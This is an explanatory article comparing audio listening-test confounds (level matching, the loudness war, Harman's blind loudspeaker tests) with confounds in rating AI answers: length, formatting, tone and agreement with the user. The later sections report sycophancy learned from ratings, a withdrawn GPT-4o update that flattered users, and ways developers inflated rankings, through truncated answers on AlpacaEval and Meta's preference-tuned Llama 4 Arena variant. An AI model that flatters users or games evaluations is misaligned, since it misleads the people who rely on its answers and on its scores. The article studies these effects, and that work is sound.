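In an experiment that compared music with and without a 10 dB difference in level, the difference significantly influenced what listeners preferred. An increase of 10 dB roughly doubles loudness, so the result is little evidence about the effect of differences smaller than a decibel.

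Between those extremes the evidence is mixed. For *Is Loud Music Better?* (2011), Inglis submitted a pop song, a jazz track and an electronic track to SoundOut, a service that plays unsigned and unlabelled tracks to reviewers over the internet. Each track was submitted in its original form, 3 dB quieter and 6 dB quieter (half the voltage). At least 80 people reviewed each of the nine versions. The overall ratings for the three versions of a track never differed by more than the service's normal variation of 5 percent.

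Two narrower ratings gave contradictory results. The original jazz track scored higher for market potential than its quieter versions, but the electronic track scored 13 percent higher when it was turned down by 6 dB. When reviewers rated how much they loved a track, rather than just liked it, the loudest versions of the pop and jazz tracks scored highest, while the electronic track's score didn't change. With so many comparisons and only three tracks, some of these differences could be due to chance.

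Inglis's reviewers also heard each track among unrelated music, not beside a louder copy of itself. People at home can turn up a quiet track. The result is evidence that people don't generally grade loud tracks higher, but a level difference might still sway someone who switches directly between two versions.

In *A comparative study on different assessment procedures applied to loudspeaker sound quality*, Koehl and Paquier (2013) matched the loudspeakers' levels in advance for one session. In another, listeners set the level of each loudspeaker before stating a preference. The ratings were very stable across the sessions. This suggests that a fixed volume, which some people find unnatural, doesn't distort preferences much. The result doesn't show that mismatched levels are harmless, since listeners who can adjust both volumes may well make them equal.

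### How to match levels

To match two amplifiers or CD players, the tester plays a steady signal through each, measures the voltage at the loudspeaker's terminals, and turns the louder one down until the readings agree. The loudspeaker has to be connected, because an amplifier's output can depend on what it is driving. A voltmeter is enough because the same loudspeaker makes the same sound when it receives the same voltage.

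Different loudspeakers produce different sound levels from the same voltage, so the tester needs to measure the level with a microphone where the listener will sit. Koehl and Paquier played continuous pink noise, a hiss with equal energy in every octave, and adjusted each loudspeaker until the meter read 80 dB. They used B-weighting, a filter that makes the meter less sensitive to deep bass, as the ear is at moderate volume. Three expert listeners then checked the match by ear with the music itself. When Koehl and Paquier measured the music, its level still varied between loudspeakers, generally by less than 1 dB.

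Software can match the loudness of recordings before the test. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) describes a digital-radio test in which engineers used an objective loudness measurement to adjust every item, so that listeners would not confuse loudness with sound quality.

How closely loudness must be matched depends on the purpose of the test. For *Hearing is Believing vs. Believing is Hearing* (1994), Toole and Olive asked 40 employees of the audio manufacturer Harman to rate loudspeakers, which were matched to within 0.5 dB using B-weighted pink noise. E. Brad Meyer and David Moran used a tolerance of 0.1 dB in 2007, when they tested whether people could tell high-resolution recordings from CD-quality copies. Clark's amplifier test for Stereo Review used an even tighter tolerance.

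| Test | Compared | Match within | As a difference in voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, 1987 | Amplifiers | 0.05 dB | 0.6% |
| Meyer and Moran, 2007 | High-resolution and CD-quality sound | 0.1 dB | 1.2% |
| Toole and Olive, 1994 | Loudspeakers | 0.5 dB | 5.9% |

Matching to within half a decibel was reasonable for Toole and Olive, because even untrained listeners could easily hear how their loudspeakers differed. An error of that size might change the result when listeners only slightly prefer one loudspeaker, but is unlikely to when the preference is clear. The other two tests were meant to find out whether any difference was audible, so a half-decibel error could have been the only thing to hear, and the testers would have attributed it to the amplifiers or the recording format. Tight matching is also easy with electronics. Bouska mentions a laboratory, described by Olive, whose switching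 equipment matched levels to within 0.03 dB.

### A single tone or wide-band noise

A tester who matches two amplifiers with one tone knows only that their outputs are equal at that frequency. This was the main complaint about the level matching in Atkinson's blind test at a 1989 hi-fi show. Atkinson compared an Adcom amplifier with a pair of VTL tube amplifiers, and he reduced the signal going into the VTLs until the outputs were equal at 1,000 hertz.

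Some visitors thought that Atkinson should have used wide-band noise, which covers the whole audible range. Stereophile reported that Atkinson considered this impractical because meter readings of noise fluctuate unless the meter averages over a long time. Another visitor wanted a sound-level meter in the room. Atkinson replied that if both amplifiers deliver the same voltage at 1 kHz to the same loudspeakers through the same cables, the sound at 1 kHz must be the same. That is correct, but the sound could still differ at other frequencies.

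Professor Herman Burstein took up this point in a letter about the test, printed in Stereophile's *Listening tests*. He imagined one amplifier that treats all frequencies equally and another that is 3 dB weaker at 50 Hz and 10 kHz. If a tester matches their levels at 1 kHz, the second has a lower total output, and many listeners would probably hear that. The amplifiers in the test differed less, but Burstein thought some very keen listeners might still notice.

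A simplified example shows why noise doesn't settle the matter either. Divide the audible range into ten octaves. Amplifier A is even throughout. Amplifier B equals it in the middle six octaves but is 1.5 dB weaker in the lowest two and the highest two. Pink noise has the same energy in each octave, so B's total power, as a share of A's, is

$$\frac{6 + 4 \times 10^{-0.15}}{10} \approx 0.88$$

which is 0.5 dB lower. The tester can correct this by turning B up by 0.5 dB, with the following result:

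| B compared with A | Matched at 1 kHz | Matched on pink noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest two octaves | −1.5 dB | −1.0 dB |
| Middle six octaves | 0 dB | +0.5 dB |
| Highest two octaves | −1.5 dB | −1.0 dB |
| Pink noise as a whole | −0.5 dB | 0 dB |

Matching levels with noise is fairer for an orchestra that fills the whole range. But on a solo voice, which lies mostly in the middle octaves, B would then be louder than A. No volume setting makes the two equally loud for all music, because their frequency responses differ in shape as well as level. AI answers present a similar problem, since two answers with the same number of words can still take up different amounts of the screen.

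A tester who wants to know whether the amplifiers differ in anything besides frequency response has to match their responses too, or choose amplifiers whose responses already fall within Clark's limits. Atkinson opposed putting equalisers, which adjust separate parts of the frequency range, into the signal path. That is defensible if the test is about the amplifiers as people buy them, since the response is part of the product. But it means the 1989 scores can't show whether the small difference visitors heard came from the amplifiers' tonal balance, the accompanying difference in total output, or something else.

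### The loudness war

Record companies have deliberately made recordings louder. A CD has a maximum signal level, so an engineer can't simply turn a recording up once its peaks reach that limit. Dynamic-range compression, which is unrelated to the compression done by codecs, turns down the loudest moments, such as drum hits, so that everything else can be raised. This increases the average level while the peaks stay the same.

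The practice became known as the loudness war. An analysis of 4,500 tracks in Sound On Sound found that the gap between peaks and average level held roughly steady in the 1980s, then fell sharply between 1990 and 2010, ending about 3 dB lower than at the start of the 1980s. In *The Loudness War*, Vickers gives Chris Isaak's "Wicked Game" as an example. The 1989 release scores 13 on a common measure of dynamic range, while the 2006 remaster scores 7 and audibly distorts the bass in the chorus.

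Vickers analyses the contest with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. If listeners favour the louder song, each company gains by making its songs louder, whatever its rivals do. Once every company has done this, no song stands out, and every recording has lost some of its contrast between loud and quiet.

Vickers (2011) found no evidence for the industry's belief that louder records sell better. Kevin Gross, an audio engineer commenting on that paper, pointed out that an author who opposes the loudness war may not look very hard for such evidence. He also raised a separate possibility, that listeners might like heavily compressed sound. People may like a loud master for its volume, for the way compression changes the music, or for both, and testers can find out which only by matching the levels.

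Listeners don't seem to care much about compression when levels are matched. Borup and Zabbal played music from four genres uncompressed and at two strengths of compression, all at the same loudness, and people struggled to tell the three versions apart. They concluded that the audible sign of compression had been the change in loudness, which their matching removed. *Perceptual effects of dynamic range compression in popular music* compares original releases with more heavily compressed remasters. Listeners showed no preference for the originals, heard no more "depth" in them, and often gave inconsistent answers about the same music.

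This result supports neither the idea that compression makes music more attractive nor the common complaint that it ruins the sound. Other experiments have found a preference for or against compression. Campbell, Paterson and van der Linde note in *Listener preferences for alternative dynamic-range-compressed audio configurations* that listeners sometimes choose compressed versions, and propose that this depends on how the engineer sets the compressor. *Muddy, muddled, or muffled?*, a 2024 paper on hearing aids, cites studies in which people with and without hearing loss tended to prefer music with little compression.

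Broadcasters and streaming services responded with loudness normalisation, which is level matching applied to a whole catalogue. Software measures the average loudness of each track, allowing for the ear's differing sensitivity to bass and treble, and turns the track up or down to a common target. If a master is 6 dB above the target, the service turns it down by 6 dB. This removes the louder master's advantage but doesn't restore its flattened drum hits. EBU (2021) sets out how radio stations should do this on air and in internet streams.

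Vickers argued that Apple could remove most of the incentive for loud masters if it turned on Sound Check, the volume normaliser in iTunes, by default. But a press article quoted on the blog Legally Sociable says that Spotify and its then rival Rdio already adjusted volume, with no noticeable effect on how people made records. The article explains that many artists want the loud sound for its own sake.

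## Handling length, formatting and tone when comparing AI answers

A streaming service can remove a loud master's advantage by turning it down. An AI answer's length, headings and lists, confident tone, and agreement with the user may sway raters in a similar way. Someone who wants to measure accuracy or usefulness has to treat these as nuisance variables, but has no equally simple way to adjust them.

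### Length

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality: intermediate, good and excellent. Practising attorneys then compared the answers in pairs. The better answer was also longer in over 99 percent of pairs, so the attorneys could have been responding to either quality or length.

To separate the two, the researchers had the model write new, longer versions of the weaker, intermediate answers. If an intermediate answer had been 400 words shorter than the excellent one, its replacement was about 400 words longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 pairs again. They had originally preferred the excellent answer 70.3 percent of the time, but they preferred it only 43.7 percent of the time over the lengthened versions.

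A simple calculation splits the excellent answers' advantage. Suppose that length added $L$ points to their win rate in the original pairs and took away $L$ points in the new ones, while everything else added $Q$ points both times:

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

Then $L$ is 13.3 and $Q$ is 7.0, so the excellent answers would win about 57 percent of the time at equal length. About two thirds of their advantage was associated with length. Yang and colleagues don't call all of this bias, because the longer versions may contain useful analysis that the short ones lack. Asking the model for a longer answer may also have changed the answer's quality in other ways.

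Votes on public sites show a weaker link. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Chatbot Arena. After they allowed for formatting, vocabulary and which models wrote the answers, an answer that was one standard deviation longer (a fairly typical difference) had 8.3 percent higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into 52 to 48.

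Length mattered more when answers were short. Greater length raised the odds of winning by 44.6 percent among short answers, enough to turn an even contest into 59 to 41, and by 6.3 percent among longer ones. This would make sense if very short answers often leave something out and long ones seldom do.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compares ratings of text with ratings of audio and reports that length affected people less when they listened than when they read.

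### Headings, bold text and lists

Language models format their answers with markdown, a set of simple symbols that a chat window turns into headings, bold text and bullet points. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how much the odds of winning rose with one standard deviation more of each feature. They did this for each feature separately, then together with other formatting, then with length and language as well, using slightly fewer votes for the last step:

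| Feature | By itself | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

The estimates shrink because these features tend to occur together. An answer with a lot of bold text is usually long and has headings and lists too, so nobody can tell from the votes alone how much bullet points affect them. Of the three formatting features, bold text kept the most stable link to the votes. A more varied vocabulary had an even stronger link, at 16.8 percent, although that may partly reflect how specific an answer was.

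Bold text raised an answer's odds of being preferred by 30.1 percent when people voted after a single question, before any allowance for length or language, and by 7.4 percent when they voted after a longer conversation. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen more of each model's work, but users choose whether to continue the conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways. *compar:IA* (2026), the site's description, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting.

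*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared markdown and plain prose directly, but with only two human raters and 30 pairs. The raters chose markdown in 34 of 60 judgements (57 percent), which could easily be chance.

### Confident and cheerful tone

A confident tone can make factual errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive answers.

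Crowd workers thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers counted fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68). This doesn't show that raters reward confidence for its own sake, since good answers may sound more confident. The error counts are stronger evidence because the researchers had an independent check on what was true. The models were from 2023 and made more mistakes than today's, but raters still have to decide which confident statements to look up.

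A cheerful tone also seems to help answers win votes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used an AI model to classify the tone of answers that people had voted on in Chatbot Arena. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. The study didn't experimentally vary the tone, so the cheerful models may also have been better in other ways.

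### Agreement with the user

In AI research, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examines 23 features of the answers in a large human preference dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though people also favoured truthful answers.

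Later work found that an answer's agreement with the user has only a small effect on which answer people choose, and that the effect depends on who is choosing. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user, then compared the grades with people's choices in three datasets. One was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which crowd workers chose the more helpful answer. Another was Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

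| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this preference for agreeable answers was reasonable, because an answer should agree with a user who is right. It is more worrying when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of raters may explain the difference. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick whichever answer they like, but people in a study of values may think harder about what a good answer should do.

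Asking raters whether an answer is biased may not solve the problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### How AI judges differ from people

Many published figures on these effects come from AI judges and may not apply to people. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges chose the longer summary in about 74 percent of decided pairs, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five AI judges chose markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the two human raters did.

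Experts can favor wordy answers almost as much as non-experts do. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely raters' choices matched a rule of always picking the wordier answer, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match. Two groups of human experts scored 0.30 and 0.32, two groups of non-experts both scored 0.37, and the AI model GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.38.

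### Making the answers equal

A tester can control a nuisance variable by making it the same in both answers. This works well for formatting, because the tester can show both answers as plain text, or in the same layout, without changing a word. It is the closest equivalent to matching the levels of two amplifiers before a listening test. But layout sometimes helps the reader, as a table does when someone wants to compare five phone contracts, and plain text would hide that advantage.

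Length is harder to equalise because somebody has to add or remove words. A tester can ask both systems for about 300 words, but the study then measures how well the systems write to that limit. This is more useful if the finished product will have the same limit.

A better design has each system write a short and a long version of every answer, then assigns the versions to pairs at random. Raters would see long against long, short against short, and both mixed combinations. The tester could then estimate the effect of asking for a longer answer separately from the difference between the systems. This design needs more judgements, and the tester still can't tell whether raters liked the extra content or just the extra length.

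### Comparing answers that already match

A tester can instead leave the answers unedited and count only pairs in which both are similar in length, for example within 10 percent of each other. Raters then see what users would see, and the analysis needs no formula to adjust for length.

Keeping only pairs of similar length wastes judgements, and the remaining pairs may not be typical. If system A usually writes twice as much as system B, the matching pairs will come from questions where A was unusually brief or B unusually thorough. Sometimes almost no pairs remain. In the original lawyers' comparisons, a tester would have found hardly any pairs in which the weaker answer was longer.

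Stratifying keeps more of the data. The tester sorts the pairs into those where A is longer and those where A is shorter, calculates A's win rate in each group, and averages the two rates. Both groups count equally even if one is much smaller, so a few unusual answers in the smaller group can have a large effect on the average.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how a developer could exploit a win rate stratified by length. They cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the other model's and about as long. This put all the bad answers in the "shorter" group and left mostly good ones in the "longer" group, which raised the stratified win rate by 40.8 percentage points.

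### Adjusting with the Bradley-Terry model

The third method is to collect the ratings as usual and adjust for length afterwards by regression, a statistical technique that estimates the effects of several factors at once. Most rankings do this with the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that reward models also use, in which the chance that people prefer system A's answer to system B's depends only on the difference between the two systems' scores, $s_A-s_B$. To allow for length, the analyst adds another term:

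$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+\gamma d)}}$$

Here $d$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $\gamma$ (gamma) measures how much that difference affects the choice. A computer finds the scores and the value of $\gamma$ that best fit all the votes. The ranking then uses only the scores, which amounts to predicting which AI would win if both answers were the same length.

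The analyst has to decide how to measure $d$. Chatbot Arena divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths. A 20-word gap then gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 words, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 words.

In an invented example, raters compare systems A and B on 1,000 questions. A wins on 580 of them, or 58 percent, and gives the longer answer on 800.

| | Comparisons | A's wins | A's win rate |
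|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 496 | 62% |
| A's answer is shorter | 200 | 84 | 42% |
| All | 1,000 | 580 | 58% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let $d$ be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. Turning the formula round, a win rate $p$ corresponds to a total of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ in the exponent, so

$$s_A - s_B + \gamma = \ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.49 \qquad s_A - s_B - \gamma = \ln\frac{0.42}{0.58} \approx -0.32$$

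Adding the two equations and halving the result gives $s_A - s_B \approx 0.08$, and subtracting them gives $\gamma \approx 0.41$. With equal lengths, A's predicted win rate is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.08}} \approx 0.52$$

So A's win rate falls from 58 percent to 52 percent. The result also becomes less certain, because it depends heavily on the 200 questions where A was briefer. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 55 to 61 percent for the raw win rate and about 48 to 56 percent for the adjusted one. A tester who reported only the raw result would be confident that A was better, but the adjusted result leaves open whether A has any lead.

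Regression uses every comparison, can adjust for several features at once, and works on votes already cast. But it adjusts only for measured features, and it assumes that their effects follow its formula. If a system never writes short answers, its length-adjusted score is a prediction of how people would rate answers they have not seen.

An AI system's advantage in ratings can also remain after adjusting for length. GitSearch, which writes notes to correct misleading social media posts, produced longer notes than people did. *GitSearch* (2026) controlled for length in a regression and found that raters still considered the system's notes more helpful. Length itself didn't predict which note they preferred.

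### How public rankings use these adjustments

Chatbot Arena introduced its adjustment, called style control, in August 2024. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, describes a regression with terms for length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. With the adjustment, some small models that gave long answers fell sharply in the rankings, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose.

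Compar:IA now turns style control on by default, and its effect can be much larger:

| Ranking | Model | Raw rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Compar:IA, July 2026 | GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Compar:IA, July 2026 | Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
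| Compar:IA, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

GPT-5.3 is first in the adjusted French ranking and forty-seventh in the raw one, and first place looks more plausible. To check whether the adjustment made the ranking a better measure of ability, Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with seven benchmarks, such as science and programming tests, that don't depend on votes. The ranking adjusted for formatting matched all seven slightly less well than the raw one did. The differences were small enough to be chance, and GPT-5.3 wasn't in the main benchmark, but they found no sign that the adjustment helped. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, also publishes both.

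AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking, offers better evidence for adjustment, but its judge is an AI model. The judge compares each system's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed opponent. Dubois and colleagues found that a developer could change the result by asking the system for longer or shorter answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself was 50 percent, as expected. Asking the tested copy to be concise lowered this to 22.9 percent, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3 percent. Adjusting for length with a regression changed these two figures to 41.9 and 51.6 percent.

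The adjustment also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, probably because the AI judge had favoured long answers more than people did and the adjustment removed some of the excess. The human votes weren't adjusted for length, so they may contain some length bias too.

Adjusting for length by regression made cheating harder, but cutting bad answers short still raised a model's win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 percent under a plain version of the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues then limited how much of a poor result the formula could attribute to length, which reduced the win rate to 12.2 percent.

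### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick. Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" in LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where it ranked second. The released model was different, and people who tried it elsewhere found it much less impressive.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the variant's comparisons. The variant's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site also changed its rules for developers and added the released version, which ranked 32nd.

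Style control had moved the variant only from second place to fifth. Rankings can exaggerate small differences in score, but the released model's much lower position suggests that length and markdown didn't fully explain the variant's high rank. Tone may have contributed, since the variant dropped in rank when Arena added emoji and cheerfulness to its adjustment. The variant may also have given answers that voters had good reason to prefer. Either way, no statistical adjustment could have shown users how good the released model was, because LMArena had been testing a different one.

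### When adjusting for length removes real quality

Turning down an amplifier changes little besides the volume, and a listener at home can turn it up again. But shortening an answer may remove something the reader needs, and the reader can ask for more only if they realise something is missing.

Suppose a user asks how to reset a phone, and a short answer lists the steps. One longer answer also warns that a reset will erase the user's photos and explains how to save them. Another praises the question, lists the same steps and then repeats them in a summary. If both are 60 words longer than the short answer, the length term in a regression adjusts their ratings by the same amount, which unfairly penalizes the useful warning as if it were padding.

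A difference in length between AI answers can come from a confounder, an outside factor that differs between the things being compared and also affects the result. If a tester lets system A write 1,000 words but stops system B at 200, the word limit is a confounder, as is an unequal volume setting in an amplifier test. The tester should always remove such a difference, preferably by giving both systems the same limit and repeating the test.

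A mediator is a step through which a system affects its own ratings. If system A explains more than system B, and raters prefer A because of the extra explanation, then length is a mediator. Adjusting for length tests only whether people would still prefer A if both answers were equally long. That may well matter to someone choosing a system for a small screen, but anyone who wants to know which system people prefer as it normally responds should use ratings that aren't adjusted for length.

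LMSYS described length as a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues described it as a mediator. The regression is almost the same either way, so the tester has to decide how to interpret the result. In most comparisons of finished AI systems, length is a mediator because the system determines how long its answers are. LMSYS acknowledged the difficulty, giving the example that step-by-step answers to a reasoning question may be both longer and more often correct.

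An editor who doesn't know which system wrote each answer could cut the padding from a sample of answers, removing only sentences that add no information. One group of raters would compare the original answers, and another would compare the edited ones. If A's lead disappeared after editing, padding had probably produced it. If A still won and its answers were still longer, the extra content was probably worth having. This takes more work than a regression, but it is closer to level matching because it leaves the useful part of each answer unchanged.

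Tone and agreement are also hard to correct for, because confidence is useful when the system is right and agreement is appropriate when the user is right. A regression that removed the effect of agreement would penalise a model for confirming that Paris is the capital of France. It makes more sense to have someone check the facts separately, then look at whether raters favoured confident or agreeable answers that were wrong.

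### Why the effect matters more in training

If raters prefer padded answers, a study can rank the wrong system first, and training on their ratings can change how a system writes. Suppose raters choose the padded version of two otherwise equal answers 55 percent of the time. A reward model that fits this preference scores the padded version $\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.2$ points higher. If the developer then trains the language model on the higher-scoring answer from each such pair, that answer is always the padded one, so the raters' slight preference becomes a consistent habit in the model. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens this effect without removing it.

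Hosking and colleagues found early signs of this in how confident answers sounded. They compared Llama 2, which Meta trained with a reward model, to a Cohere model that learned from preference scores less directly. Among answers that people rated equally good, Llama 2's were more assertive. The two models differed in other ways too, so training on ratings may not be the cause. When Dubois and colleagues adjusted AlpacaEval for length, the models that lost most were open models trained on preferences. Some of them may have learned to write at length because the ranking rewarded it. As in the loudness war, each developer could gain by doing more of what raters liked, even if users ended up with worse answers.

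AI judges can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasised values the researchers thought likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played down those values. The effect was modest, but OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users too much.

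Developers can reduce these effects before training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often the preferred answers agree with users who are wrong, and giving more weight to examples that correct such users. Other researchers have built reward models that estimate length and quality separately, so that developers can train on quality alone. A ranking can show raw and adjusted results side by side and let readers choose, but training needs a single score for each answer, so the developer has to decide in advance how much a longer answer is worth.

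## Hiding which product or model is being rated

Raters may know what a loudspeaker costs or which company made a chatbot, and this can affect their ratings. No adjustment to the sound or text, such as matching volume or cutting padding, removes that knowledge, so the tester has to withhold it. To find out how much it matters, a tester can run the same comparison both blind and sighted.

### The Harman loudspeaker experiments

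When Sean Olive joined Harman to introduce double-blind product tests, some of the marketing, sales and engineering staff objected. As audio professionals, they believed that brand and appearance didn't influence them. Olive (2009), in *The Dishonesty of Sighted Listening Tests*, recalls that no published study could prove them right or wrong, so he and Floyd Toole ran the 1994 experiments on 40 of the company's employees. The listeners rated four loudspeakers:

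| Loudspeaker | Maker | Description |
|---|---|---|
| G | Harman | Large and expensive, tuned for German taste |
| D | Harman | Same cabinet and drivers as G, tuned for the rest of Europe |
| T | A competitor | Large, $3,600, praised in the hi-fi press |
| S | Harman | Very small, cheap and plastic, with a separate bass unit |

Toole and Olive included S as an "honesty check", because it had sounded better in earlier tests than its size and price suggested. Listeners rated their preferences on a ten-point scale. A gap of half a point meant a slight preference, about 1.5 points a moderate one, and more than 2 a strong one.

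In the blind sessions, a screen of loudspeaker cloth hid all four loudspeakers. In the sighted sessions, the testers removed the screen and announced each loudspeaker's brand, model and price before the music began. Everyone heard 30-second loops from four recordings, then heard them again after the testers moved the loudspeakers.

In the main experiment, 25 people listened blind and 15 others listened sighted. The sighted group gave higher ratings to the big, expensive G and D. Blind listeners slightly preferred S to T, while sighted listeners preferred T to S. Many of the sighted listeners admitted afterwards that they had expected S to sound worse. If seeing the products did not affect their relative ratings, a shift this large would appear in about one in 80 experiments (p = 0.012).

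Four experienced listeners also did both versions, in the same seats. When they listened blind, the ratings were close, with D and S slightly ahead. When they could see the loudspeakers, the ratings for G and D rose enough to suggest a moderate preference, while T's rose a little and S's fell a little.

### Knowing the brand made ratings less responsive to the sound

A loudspeaker sounds different in different positions because the room strengthens some notes and weakens others. In the blind sessions of the main experiment, position affected the ratings more than the choice of loudspeaker did. Listeners had no clear favourite in one arrangement and strong preferences in the other. Listeners who could see the loudspeakers had strong preferences in both arrangements, and their ratings barely changed when the loudspeakers were moved.

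Toole and Olive report something similar for the music. The four experienced listeners' blind ratings varied from one recording to the next, as usually happens in such tests, but their sighted ratings hardly varied. The statistics printed with the paper support these findings to different degrees. Each figure below is the probability of an effect at least this large if seeing the loudspeakers made no difference:

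| Effect of seeing the loudspeakers | Main experiment | Same four listeners |
|---|---|---|
| It changed their ratings relative to one another | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| It changed how much position mattered | 0.035 | 0.070 |
| It changed how much the music mattered | 0.61 | 0.080 |

The evidence on position is fairly good, since both experiments agree. The result on music comes from four people and could well be due to chance.

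A simple model explains how knowledge could add bias and reduce sensitivity at the same time. Suppose a listener's rating $R$ is a weighted average of the quality they hear, $H$, and the quality they expect, $E$:

$$R = wH + (1-w)E$$

A blind listener has no particular expectation of any one product, so $w$ is close to 1. If a loudspeaker deserves a 5 in one position and a 7 in another, it gets a 5 and a 7. A sighted listener who expects an 8 from such an expensive product, and gives the sound only a quarter of the weight, would rate it 7.25 and 7.75. Both ratings are too high, and the two-point difference has shrunk to half a point. An analyst could subtract a fixed bonus for the brand if its size were known, but subtraction can't restore the original difference, because the ratings have lost most of the information about the sound.

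The listeners may still have heard the difference. Toole and Olive suggest that someone who has already given an opinion of Brand X may not want to contradict it when the same loudspeaker sounds different later. Hiding the loudspeaker's identity solves the problem whether or not listeners heard the difference.

All the listeners in both experiments worked for Harman, which also made three of the four loudspeakers, though loyalty didn't stop them from rating S poorly. In the main experiment, different people did the blind and sighted tests, so the two groups may have had different tastes. The four experienced listeners did both tests but always did the blind one first, so practice or tiredness could have affected their sighted ratings. But the same biases appeared in both experiments, and each of these last two problems affected only one, so neither can explain both results.

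Toole and Olive also expected weaker biases among products that differ more, since none of these loudspeakers was bad. Experienced listeners were no less susceptible to the biases than the others.

Olive reports that in the blind tests, neither German listeners nor anyone else reliably preferred either G or D, so Harman stopped making a separate German version.

### Holt's "dramatic" differences

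J. Gordon Holt, the founder of *Stereophile*, had reviewed equipment by ear for many years and was sure he would hear differences between amplifiers in a blind test. He later admitted that he could be so sure because he had never taken one. He took his first when the amplifier designer Bob Carver visited the magazine. Carver claimed that his M1.0t sounded identical to an expensive tube amplifier. Holt and John Atkinson had concluded that it didn't, and Holt had called some of the differences "dramatic".

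In his account for Stereophile, Holt says that the differences were "very small" during the test and that he struggled to hear any. He still identified the amplifier correctly in four of five trials. Someone guessing would get at least four right about 19 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence that he heard something. Measurements partly supported him, because the amplifiers' outputs differed by more than the amount Carver had said would be inaudible. Holt may have heard a real difference but misjudged its size.

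Something other than hiding the names may have shrunk the difference. Before the blind trials, Holt had compared the amplifiers informally for about an hour with a switch and heard no dramatic difference. He blamed the switch and its wiring, but the differences didn't return when Carver's equipment was out of the circuit. Perhaps hearing the amplifiers in quick succession corrected an exaggerated memory of how much they differed. Holt instead blamed the pressure of formal testing, but that doesn't explain the result of the relaxed comparison beforehand.

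His experience was common. Clark (1991) reports that listeners often fail to prove they can hear a difference that they noticed in uncontrolled listening.

Nobody can keep scoring well in a blind test of amplifiers unless the amplifiers differ, so a good score is evidence about both the listener and the equipment. A poor score may reflect either one. People in the same room get different scores, and a later column in Stereophile concludes from this that a blind test measures the listeners and not the amplifiers, which is half right.

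Holt eventually criticized his own side. In an interview that Olive quotes, he said high-end audio had lost its credibility by refusing "basic honesty controls" such as double-blind testing.

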